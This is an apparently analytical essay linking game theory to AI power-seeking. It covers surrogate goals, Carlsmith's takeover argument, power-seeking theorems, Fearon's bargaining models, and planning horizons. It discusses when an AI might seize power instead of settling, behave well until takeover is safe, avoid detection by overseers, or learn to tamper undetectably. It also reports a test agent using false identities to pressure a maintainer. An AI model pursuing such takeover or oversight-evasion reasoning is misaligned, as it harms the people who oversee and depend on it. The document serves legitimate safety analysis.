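Fine-tuning matched the model's usual responses most closely, and the three-step method was a close second. The single prompt did much worse than both, and the trained translator also did better than the single prompt. The score was the average squared difference between two probabilities of giving in, so a score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

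The ranking changes when side effects are included. A model with a surrogate goal should not start protecting banknotes when nobody is making threats, so the team wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but no one makes a threat. The three-step method changed behaviour by 1 to 5 per cent, the single prompt by a little over 5 per cent, and fine-tuning by about 9 per cent. When the model could not reason before answering, the single prompt changed behaviour by more than 10 per cent. The single prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard ability tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores held up. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall.

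The paper appeared in April 2026, but its fine-tuning was done in April 2024 on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. This weakens the comparison, because no other model was fine-tuned, and on GPT-3.5 the three-step method produced valid answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, mainly because the model refused to translate threats. A newer model might reverse the ranking, or might need only the prompt.

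The team also had to prompt the models to show the behaviour it wanted to preserve. In early trials some models never gave in to threats, which would have made any surrogate goal trivial to adopt. Others, including strong ones, gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so they were not judging threats at all. The final prompts told the models to resist weak threats and yield to highly effective ones, with examples of each. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might also run its own adverts, and nobody has said what the equivalent reply to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a later test could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat, which would show whether the threatener really loses nothing.

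## Agreeing or seizing: when gaining power beats a settlement

A successful threat still ends in an agreement, but a strong enough party can take what it wants without one. Arguments that AI systems might one day seize power from people depend on when a planner would prefer this to an agreement, and they also cover the abilities it would need.

### What takeover arguments assume

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six claims. The first is that building a certain kind of AI system will become possible and affordable by 2070. The fifth is that such systems will permanently take power from nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He put the chance that all six hold at about 5 per cent, and raised it to more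 than 10 per cent in May 2022. The systems he has in mind have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

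A system with strategic awareness could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans. It therefore needs a model of how the people who oversee it would respond. The Go program AlphaGo predicts its opponent's replies but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board.

The system could seek power only because it helps with some other aim. Carlsmith uses "power" for whatever helps agents with many different aims pursue them, so a planner with almost any aim could find it useful. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. He illustrates it with an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders had no direct use for the ramps, but they learned to lock them away because the seekers could use them to climb over the hiders' walls.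 Party A did much the same when it bought out B's only other customer.

In a later essay, Carlsmith adds more conditions. The system's behaviour has to come from its planning, and a language model may be able to plan without doing so for every answer. The system has to stick to its plan and care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. Its search for plans also has to include a takeover. Someone who goes out for coffee does not consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea if they did.

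### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned "useful for many aims" into a quantity. Their agent moves between states, and a goal assigns a reward to each state. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent's power in a state is how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

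power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals of (best total reward from this state − reward for this state now)

The subtraction leaves out the reward for the agent's starting point, which the agent cannot change. The fraction turns the total into a reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If it can visit the second state but has to come straight back, its power is 0.59 when γ is 0.9. With *n* states to settle in, power is *n*/(*n* + 1), so the second state adds 0.17 and the eleventh adds less than 0.01.

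Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. For example, if an agent will end up in one of three states and being switched off is one of them, a random goal ranks "off" highest only a third of the time. The theorem covers agents that plan perfectly, and the researchers left extending it to trained systems for later work. The result also depends on which goals are possible, since an agent that earns rewards only for being off has the most power when it is off.

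Developers do not pick an AI system's goals at random, so a result about most goals has limited bearing on any one system. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) relays Ben Garfinkel's analogy: most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car not to work. How closely training can control a system's goals is an open empirical question.

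What an agent can achieve depends on what other agents do. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (a project Turner supervised) therefore defines a player's power as the best result it could get, averaged over its possible goals, given the strategies the other players are actually using. B can get 6 if A offers Y but only 1 if A makes the cut and offers Z, so A's choice of plan changes B's power.

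Stavrianos proved that in games whose payoffs always add up to the same total, the players' powers add up to at least that total, and match it only in equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players always play rock, each could win every round by switching to paper, so each has a power of 1 although the payoffs sum to 0. If both play each move a third of the time, neither can gain by switching, and each has a power of 0. As players improve, they stop leaving each other openings, and one player can then gain power only if another loses it.

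One reader thought the theorem only formalised something obvious. Turner replied that he had not believed it at first, because he expected the players' powers to add up to the same total however they played. He acknowledges that his definition of power takes the other players' strategies as given, so it does not capture the advantage that a driver in Chicken gets by visibly committing first.

An agent can also try to limit the power that others have over it. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) measures this power as the reward an agent would lose if a partner turned against it for one step. In the paper's example, two players who both choose X get 3 each, but a player who chooses X gets 0 if the other attacks. Choosing Y guarantees 2 and leaves a cooperating partner with its full 3. If the chance of an attack is *p*, X is worth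 3 − 3*p* on average, so Y is better when *p* is above 1/3.

They trained agents in a cooperative cooking game to give some weight to this kind of vulnerability, and the agents depended less on each other than agents trained only on the task. A player that adopts this caution gives something up but takes nothing from its partner, whereas A's cut reduced what B could get elsewhere. A planner that wants to be safe from others therefore doesn't need to seek power over them.

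### Weighing a takeover against the alternative

A planner that would find power useful may still have better things to do. In Carlsmith's example, an employee considers hacking her company's payment system. If she succeeds, she gets $10 million and has to live under a false identity. He thinks her decision depends on five things, and the same five apply to an AI system considering a takeover:

- *N*, how much she values her best honest option, which is keeping her job
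- *G*, how much she values success
- *I*, how much she dislikes what she would have to do on the way, such as lying and stealing
- *F*, how much she values the outcome if she fails, which may be negative
- *p*, her chance of success

With all the values on one scale, she does better to steal if

*p*(*G* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*

If *N* is 10, *G* is 30, *I* is 5 and *F* is −15, she needs a 63 per cent chance of success, so at even odds she keeps her job.

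| Change | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| She has no scruples (*I* = 0) | 56% |
| Getting caught costs her little (*F* = −2) | 44% |
| Her job is worth nothing to her (*N* = 0) | 38% |

Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments for AI takeover avoid most of this arithmetic by assuming an AI system so capable that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Its chance of success is then close to 1, so *F* hardly matters. It can also choose a route that it has no scruples about, which removes *I*. The system then has reason to take over if it prefers the resulting world even slightly to its best alternative. Carlsmith says his own 2021 report also neglected the other factors.

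If a takeover might fail, the conclusion depends much more on what the system wants. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system whose task is to make one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. If the system is already 99.9 per cent sure that it exists, a takeover with a 1 per cent chance of getting the paperclip destroyed would leave the system worse off.

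Some people object that intelligent humans do not all try to gain power, so intelligent machines need not either. Carlsmith replies that whether people seek power often depends on how much effort it takes. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque.

### The range of deals

In a reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI system would usually do better without violence. If it wanted paperclips, for example, it could sell its work, save the money and buy a vast number of them. A war would be expensive and might fail, and other AI systems would also have reasons to resist it. The political scientist James Fearon had worked out this logic for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

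Two sides contest a prize worth 1. The stronger side would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost it *a* and the other side *b*. War is then worth *p* − *a* to the stronger side and 1 − *p* − *b* to the weaker side. These are their outside options, so both prefer any deal that gives the stronger side a share between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

The width of this range, *a* + *b*, is the surplus from a deal, which is what they save by not fighting. It is positive whenever war costs anything.

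| | Stronger side wins with probability 0.6 | Stronger side wins with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| War is worth, to the stronger side | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| War is worth, to the weaker side | 0.3 | 0 |
| Stronger side's share in deals both prefer | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.1 |

In both columns, fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If the stronger side gets better at planning a war and its chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the weaker side's share under the Nash rule falls from 0.4 to 0.1, even though nobody fights in either case and the surplus is still 0.2. A side that is better at winning wars therefore gets a larger share in a negotiation even if no war happens. The weaker side also needs to be able to predict how a war would go, because otherwise it cannot tell whether an offer of 0.1 reflects its real chance of winning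 or is a bluff.

This makes Barnett's argument less reassuring. He is right that fighting wastes resources, but avoiding a war does not protect the weaker side's share. He accepts that AI systems might lawfully acquire almost all the wealth, and does not think this would be very bad in itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that such systems might later use legal means to reduce people's rights and numbers. Barnett's argument also assumes that an AI system can own property and make contracts. A system that cannot keep what it earns has less to gain from acquiring wealth lawfully.

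An easy takeover is the extreme case of the same model. If the stronger side is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting, war is worth the full 1 to it, and no deal can be worth more.

### Why sides fight anyway

Fearon asked why wars happen when both sides would prefer some deal to fighting. One of his answers is that each side may know things about its own strength that the other does not. Suppose that the prize is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The weaker side thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its opponent has a plan that would win 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it expects the opponent to win 60 per cent of the time. Offering the opponent 0.8 avoids war for certain and leaves the weaker side 0.2. Offering 0.5 leaves it 0.5 if the opponent has no such plan, but leads to a war worth 0 to it if the opponent does. The lower offer is worth 0.35 on average,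 so the weaker side makes it and risks a war.

An opponent with the better plan can't prove it just by saying so, because an opponent without one would make the same claim. Revealing the plan might ruin it, since the weaker side could then close any gap in its defences that the plan relies on. A planner whose strength depends on secrecy will therefore struggle to bargain with it.

Fearon's other main answer is that a side may be unable to promise not to use its future strength. Suppose the prize yields 1 in every period and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, so the stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One side would win a war now with probability 0.5, but from the next period on its chance will be only 0.1. A war costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the prize for good.

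1. If the weakening side fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
2. If it waits, a war in the next period would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to the rising side.
3. The rising side will then accept no deal worth less than 8, which leaves the weakening side at most 2.
4. Seen from now, that 2 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Even if the weakening side takes everything in the first period, waiting is worth at most 1 + 1.8 = 2.8.

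It therefore fights, although war leaves the two sides with 8 in total instead of the 10 they would have had in peace. The rising side would promise the other side a larger share later, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong. An outside authority that could enforce the promise would prevent the war. So would an immediate payment of more than 1.2, if the rising side could borrow against its future share.

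A slower shift in power can also prevent a fight. If the weakening side's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.2 and then 0.1, it can take the whole prize for three periods before the decline is complete. Waiting is then worth up to 4.17, more than fighting is worth. Both sides look equally far ahead and predict each other equally well in the two versions, so the speed of the shift decides whether they fight.

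Carlsmith describes a similar difficulty for people who try to share power with AI systems that have already seized some. If the systems have long-term goals, they would have reasons to keep increasing their share, so he doubts that a compromise would last. He also expects that a system with such goals might behave well while seeking power openly was too risky, as the rising side does in Fearon's model. The weakening side could be people who see AI systems overtaking them, or an AI system that expects its developers to replace it with a stronger one and cares about what happens after that.

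### Means other than foresight about people

In Fearon's model, anything that raises *p* helps. Carlsmith lists what an AI system might use in an attempt to gain power, and much of it has little to do with predicting people:

- **Technical access.** A system that can break into computers could steal money or data, or run factories and weapons that need no human operators. The result depends on the defences it meets.
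- **Speed.** Computer chips run at about 2 billion cycles a second, while a nerve cell fires at most a few hundred times. Laboratory experiments and building work would still take time, which limits how fast a system could develop new technology.
- **Numbers.** With more computing power, a system could run many copies of itself, and these might share information and coordinate better than groups of people can. Copies made to want power for themselves might not cooperate.

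Carlsmith notes that being better than any individual person is not enough, because the system would face organisations with good technology, including other AI systems. Some of the means on his list require a good model of people. A system that wants workers has to pay, persuade or frighten them, and one that wants to stay hidden has to know what its overseers will notice. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a test agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

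A system that can run a power station without staff does not need to persuade the staff. Technical skill can therefore replace foresight about people more easily in a takeover than in a negotiation, where the planner needs the other side's consent. Technical skill also gets a side better terms in a negotiation. A side that raises its chance of winning a conflict from 0.6 to 0.9 by hacking gets the same larger share as one that does so by predicting its opponent. Success in bargaining with a weaker party is therefore poor evidence that a system understands the people it bargains with.

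## How far ahead each task must look

Bargaining and power-seeking differ less in how far ahead an agent must look than in how long they take. Two parties can settle a sale in an afternoon, while seizing a market or a country may take years. But a bargainer has to know what would happen if the other side refused and the talks dragged on, and a party to a lasting agreement has to care about what happens long after the signing.

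### Bargaining by turns

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of bargaining over time. Two players, A and B, are dividing a prize worth 1. A proposes a split, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, B makes the next proposal, and they keep alternating until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the prize for both players by the discount factor δ, here 0.9.

If both know which round is the last, backward induction gives the split. (A party that would do equally well either way accepts.)

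1. With one round, B gains nothing by refusing, so A keeps 1.
2. With two rounds, B makes the last proposal and would keep the whole prize, which is worth 0.9 to B now. A has to offer 0.9 and keeps 0.1.
3. With three rounds, A makes the last proposal. In the second round B would therefore have to offer A 0.9 and keep 0.1, which is worth 0.09 to B now. A offers 0.09 and keeps 0.91.

A's share is 0.18 with four rounds and 0.84 with five. This gap shrinks slowly as rounds are added, and A's share is still 0.46 with 20 rounds and 0.58 with 21. Whoever makes the last proposal has the advantage, so a planner that stops one round short can get the answer badly wrong. In the three-round game, an A that looked only two rounds ahead would offer 0.9, ten times as much as it needed to.

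Without a last round, backward induction has nowhere to start. Rubinstein used the fact that the game looks the same to whoever is about to propose. Call the proposer's share *x*. A party that refuses becomes the proposer one round later and gets *x* then, which is worth δ*x* now, so the proposer has to offer δ*x* and keeps the rest:

*x* = 1 − δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.9, A keeps 0.526 and B immediately accepts 0.474. Rubinstein proved that no other split meets Selten's stricter definition of equilibrium. This game has no last round, yet the calculation takes one line, while a planner working backward through the 21-round game needs 21 steps. A task's horizon is therefore a poor measure of how much search it needs.

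How much an agent values future payoffs matters more than how far ahead it searches. If A proposes first and the two sides have different discount factors, A gets (1 − δB)/(1 − δAδB). When δA is 0.9 and δB is 0.8, A gets 0.71. If they swap discount factors, A gets 0.36. The more patient side does better because it loses less by refusing an offer.

### How many rounds people look ahead

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, ran a three-round version with real money. The two sides had about $5 to divide, and the sum halved each time they failed to agree. In the last round the first proposer would keep all $1.25, so in the second round the other side would offer $1.25 and keep $1.25. The first proposer should therefore open by offering $1.25 and keeping $3.75.

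People offered $2.11 on average, much nearer to an equal split. They may have been kind, feared an angry refusal, or failed to work backwards. To separate these explanations, the researchers had some participants play against "robots", computer players that everyone knew would play the equilibrium strategy. Robots have no feelings about fairness, yet offers to them fell only to $1.84. After participants had learned backward induction, they offered robots $1.22. So about 30 per cent of the drop came from replacing the person with a robot, and about 70 per cent from teaching backward induction.

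The researchers also recorded which amounts each participant looked up on a computer display and for how long. Backward induction has to begin with the sum available in the last round. Untrained participants did not look at the amounts in the right order or for long enough to be using it, and the published version describes their searches as limited lookahead. These records are stronger evidence than the offers alone, because a generous offer is consistent with many kinds of reasoning. The instruction may also have hinted at what the experimenters wanted, but it is unlikely to have produced offers so close to $1.25 unless people had learned the method.

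Johnson and colleagues found that when trained bargainers met untrained ones, offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. Seeing three rounds ahead helps a bargainer less when the other side can't, since an untrained counterparty may reject an offer that it should accept under backward induction. A good response model therefore has to include the other side's short horizon.

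These sums were small. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions with more at stake, using more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants spin a wheel in turn and the highest total that does not go over the limit wins. Nothing is hidden, and backward induction gives the best strategy, but as the title indicates, contestants failed at it too.

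### Keeping an agreement

In Rubinstein's model the game ends when the parties agree, but most settlements have to hold afterwards, when each side could gain by breaking the agreement. This is usually modeled as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gets R when both cooperate and P when both defect, and a lone defector gets T. Cooperation unravels if both sides know which round is the last, so the model assumes either that there is always another round or that the discount factor δ accounts for the chance that the game ends.

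Let both sides cooperate until someone defects, and defect for ever after that. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1:

- cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- defecting now is worth 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| δ | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
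| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

Above the threshold, cooperation can last but isn't guaranteed, because two sides that expect each other to defect will keep defecting at any δ.

If punishment lasts forever, one mistake ruins the agreement for good. Suppose instead that both sides defect for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperating. A defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in each round of punishment. One round is never enough to deter defection, because a loss of 2 later weighs less than a gain of 2 now. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires δ of about 0.62 or more, and three are enough if δ is about 0.54 or more. A patient party therefore needs to look only two or three rounds ahead to see that defecting brings no net gain.

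How far ahead a party searches is separate here from how much it values the future. A party that searches a hundred rounds ahead with a discount factor of δ = 0.3 will defect, and so will a party with δ = 0.9 that searches only the current round. Someone who wants a counterparty to keep its word has to check both its search depth and its discount factor.

Patience also makes gaining power more worthwhile. In the earlier example with three deals, a selfish A would not pay 3 to cut off B's other customer, because the cut improved its one deal by only 2. If they deal every round and the cut is permanent, A gains 2 each round, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total, which exceeds 3 when δ is above 1/3. So an A patient enough to honour the Prisoner's Dilemma agreement above would also make the cut, unless B could punish it. Two or three rounds of retaliation might deter A, but B may be unable to keep that up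 once it has no other customer.

### Long plans against resistance

A plan to take something from an unwilling party usually has many steps, and the chances of success at each step multiply. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time and one failure ruins the plan, a 20-step plan succeeds about 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20), and a 50-step plan about 8 per cent.

A long plan is much more likely to succeed if the planner can retry each failed step once without penalty. A step then fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25 per cent of the time, so all fifty steps succeed 88 per cent of the time.

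But in a contest, a failure often reveals to the other side what the planner is doing. A regulator that finds one forged document will read the rest of the file, and a guard who notices a forced lock will change all the locks. Suppose each time a first try fails, there is some chance the other side notices and stops the whole plan. If it doesn't, the planner gets its second try.

| Chance that a failed first try ends the plan | 20 steps succeed | 50 steps succeed |
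|---|---|---|
| 0% (the retry is free) | 95% | 88% |
| 20% | 79% | 55% |
| 50% | 59% | 26% |
| 100% (no retry) | 36% | 8% |

A defender who notices only one failure in five cuts the long plan's chances from 88 to 55 per cent, so watching for failed attempts is a defence that takes little effort. The table still overstates the planner's chances, because it assumes that a warned defender either stops everything or learns nothing, but a real defender might make every later step harder.

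A negotiator can retry a rejected proposal with little loss. Suppose a firm and a union have to agree on 50 clauses, and the union would accept the firm's first draft of each 95 per cent of the time. When the union rejects a draft, it still wants a contract, so it will usually say what is wrong, and the second draft is more likely to succeed than the first. In Rubinstein's model, a refusal shrinks the prize by a tenth for both sides but does not end the talks. A mediocre planner can therefore get through a long negotiation, because the counterparty corrects its mistakes, but it would have little hope of carrying out a plot with as many steps.

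A planner that can choose its steps may be more likely to succeed than this arithmetic suggests. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the planner would complete 50 steps without any retries 61 per cent of the time. It can also look for shorter plans, or for steps that would look innocent if they failed. For example, a company whose offer to buy a competitor is refused is unlikely to alarm anyone, and it can make another offer next year.

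### Whether long horizons favour machines

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems will ever have a large advantage at long-term planning. They accept that AI may far surpass people at tasks that can be judged on completion, such as designing a bridge or writing a program. They call these short-term goals, even when the work takes ingenuity. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has been carried out.

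Barak and Edelman first argue that forecasting errors grow the further ahead anyone looks, until even the best method does no better than a simple rule of thumb. In weather forecasting, for example, big computer models beat simple ones over days but lose that advantage at longer range. They expect the same of economies and politics, because these involve so many agents who are each hard to predict. Extra intelligence would then help most at medium range, where the future is neither obvious nor impossible to predict.

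They also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, although the executives earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to running a large organisation, they argue, executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

Another argument is that long plans are hard to learn through training. Suppose a system gets its reward only at the end of a long series of steps, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end. The chance that an untrained system ever reaches the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, by the same arithmetic as the 50-step plot, so the system has almost nothing to learn from.

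Barak and Edelman conclude that the contest to worry about is between an AI system with long-term goals and people helped by short-term AI systems. They say people would lose control only if long-term planners were far more useful in several key fields than all the short-term tools. They expect that an AI engineer might dominate a human one, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any.

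On the forum LessWrong, Vanessa Kosoy objected to the argument from chaos in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. She argued that weather varies within fixed limits, so today's weather is little help in predicting the distant future, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time, so an early lead in them can last. Barak answered that a simple rule captures most of such a trend and that the rest is noise. That answer works better for forecasting than for acting, because a castle on a hill stays useful to its owner even if nobody can predict which battles will be fought around it.

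Others disputed the inference from the Swedish scores. Boards choose executives for many traits at once, which lowers the average on each. Suppose boards picked people who were three standard deviations above average on an equal mix of 12 unrelated traits, including intelligence. Those people would average only 0.87 standard deviations above the mean on intelligence, almost exactly the Swedish figure for large firms. Intelligence would still help at every level. The Swedish figures also rise with firm size, from 0.4 for the smallest firms to 0.85 for the largest. The scores therefore cannot show that a system far outside the human range would gain little from its intelligence, though these arguments don't establish what such a system could do.

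Another reader accepted the conclusion for the sake of argument, but replied that a system with no advantage at long plans would make short ones where it did have an advantage, such as breaking into as many computers as it could. A plan of five steps, each 95 per cent likely to succeed, works 77 per cent of the time. This seems the most damaging reply, because the system could still win even if Barak and Edelman are right about long horizons.

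Training could also lengthen a system's horizon by accident. Developers who find out weeks later that a system tampered with its results may train it on those cases. The system might learn to stop tampering, or it might learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later, which requires looking further ahead. Barak and Edelman think a long-term goal would emerge reliably only if it were linked to what the training rewards. Critics answer that doing well in training serves almost any long-term goal, since a system that did badly would have its goals changed. Both sides called the scenario speculative.

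One comment supports the essay with an argument about bargaining. If people with AI advisers are about as capable as an AI system acting alone, others will prefer to deal with the people, whom they have more reason to trust. Because most long plans need allies, that preference could decide which side wins.

### Long tasks with nobody in the way

Since 2022 AI systems have become able to do much longer tasks. The best-known measure is the time horizon from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026 one of the measure's main developers wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. The following month METR estimated 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error, quoted in the newsletter *AI 157 Burn the Boats*,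 ran from 6 to 98 hours because the model could do nearly all of the test's tasks. METR has since lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. It puts a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

These results are weak evidence about plotting, for two reasons. First, the same developer stresses that a time horizon measures an amount of human labour, not how long a model can work independently. Second, most are software tasks in which nobody is trying to stop the model. When a program fails its tests, the model can read the error and try again.

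That matters more as tasks grow. If a project has ten tasks in a row, each at the model's horizon, the model completes each task half the time and, without retries, finishes the project 0.1 per cent of the time. If it can see its failures and make up to four independent attempts at each task, it finishes the project 52 per cent of the time. An opponent who responds to the first failure takes away those retries.

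METR's results don't refute Barak and Edelman either. Someone can check a piece of software when it is done, so by their definition a 12-hour programming task is still short-term. But the growth does show that AI systems are quickly becoming useful for longer tasks, and the essay doesn't estimate where this will stop.

### Learning long plans from wins and losses

Unlike METR's tasks, games have opponents. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play an online war game. Two players move armies across a grid at the same time, each seeing only the squares next to their own territory, and the first to capture the other's base wins. Games between copies of the program last about 730 turns on average.

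The game rewards players for giving up units now to gain more later. Capturing a neutral castle takes 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces one unit every other turn, so replacing them takes 80 to 100 turns. Meanwhile the player has a weaker army, and an opponent who notices can attack. A player therefore has to consider both how many units the castle will produce and what the opponent could do before the lost units are replaced.

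The program learned all this by playing against its current self. It received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of each game, with no human games to copy and no smaller rewards for taking territory. By Barak and Edelman's reasoning this should be very hard, and at first it was. An untrained program moving at random almost never finds a distant base, so it almost never wins. Straka and colleagues solved the problem by starting with short games, in which the two bases were only 2 to 6 squares apart, and widening the gap in five stages, up to 17 to 28 squares. The program moved up a stage once it could beat a random player in 60 per cent of test games.

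After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program joined the game's public rankings for two months. It came first in all ten weekly tables, which the researchers rightly count as a single result, not ten. It won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games. Against the two strongest human players it won 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. As with Ataraxos, these results do not rule out weaknesses that a trained attacker could find.

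Smaller rewards along the way did help early in training. In a separate comparison, programs that received them led those that did not by 150 Elo points after one day and by 90 after two. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to keep shrinking with more training, but they did not run the comparison long enough to test this.

The program doesn't look ahead while it plays. Running on a laptop, the network picks a move twice a second, directly from its current view of the game and its memory. Its foresight comes from the millions of games it trained on. One part of the network seems to track where the enemy base must be. After the two armies had met, but while the base was still hidden, that part's attention was centred on the right area or the one next to it 79 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a random guess. The researchers caution that they have not shown that the program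 uses this to choose its moves.

A policy trained over a long horizon can still miss good immediate moves. In *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubíček, Burch and Lisý (2023) trained a network for three days on a small version of Battleships, using the method behind DeepNash. In one late position only five squares were worth shooting at, and the network chose one of them less than 45 per cent of the time. Adding a few moves of lookahead during play made the program stronger in Battleships and in a bidding game called Goofspiel. Long-horizon training and short search during play are therefore complementary, and a planner can use both.

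The Generals.io result is limited as evidence about real plots, for a reason Barak and Edelman anticipated. They attributed the success of game-playing programs to the narrow range of legal moves and the freedom to reset the game and try again. Straka and colleagues built a simulator that plays more than 40 million turns a second, so their program could lose a great many games while learning to win. A 730-turn game also lasts only about six minutes. The result shows that a system can learn long plans against a hidden, resisting opponent, even when the reward comes only at the end. It does not show how a system could learn them where each failed attempt sets the system back and warns the people it targeted.

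Payne's nuclear games are closer to that situation, because the language models had no chance to practise. The models that misjudged GPT-5.2 as a deadline approached faced the same difficulty as Rubinstein's parties, for whom a known last round changes the value of every earlier offer.

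## What is hard to compute, and the problem of many opponents

The games so far were small enough to solve by hand. Larger ones can be too hard for any computer, depending on the kind of game as well as its size. Computer scientists measure difficulty by how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose a problem contains *n* pieces of data and a computer does a billion steps a second. When *n* = 60, a method that takes *n*³ steps finishes in a fraction of a millisecond, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 36 years.

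Four classes of problem come up in work on games:

- P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.
- NP contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, as anyone can check a completed sudoku.
- PPAD contains searches for something that certainly exists. In the standard example, a person stands at one end of a path that never forks. The path must have another end, but it may be too long to walk.
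- NEXP contains yes-or-no questions for which the evidence may be so long that checking it takes exponential time.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete or PPAD-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. NEXP-complete problems have been proved to have no fast method.

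| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game | P |
| Find an equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game | PPAD-complete |
| Find an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game | at least as hard as the two-player general-sum case |
| Find an equilibrium between two teams of two | PPAD-complete |
| Decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with a total payoff above some level | NP-complete |
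| Find the best commitment in a two-player game given as a payoff table | P |
| Find the best commitment in a game of several moves | NP-hard |
| Decide whether two teammates who see different things and cannot talk have a good enough joint plan | NEXP-complete |

### One opponent or several

In a two-player zero-sum game, a planner looks for the probabilities that guarantee it the highest average payoff, *v*. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, sets this out as a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve in polynomial time. It has one condition for each of the opponent's moves. In rock-paper-scissors, if the planner plays the three moves with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the conditions are

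*v* ≤ *p* − *s* (against rock)

*v* ≤ *s* − *r* (against paper)

*v* ≤ *r* − *p* (against scissors)

Adding them gives 3*v* ≤ 0, so no strategy guarantees more than 0, which playing each move a third of the time guarantees.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the planner can plan for the worst reply, because the reply that hurts the planner most is also the best one for the opponent. In a general-sum game, the planner's best move depends on what the opponent will do, which depends in turn on what the planner does. If the planner knew which moves each side uses in equilibrium, simple equations would give the probabilities. But with 20 moves a side, there are about a trillion combinations of moves the two sides might use, and every known method takes exponential time on some games. Researchers proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for four players, then for three, and *Settling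 the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) proved it for two.

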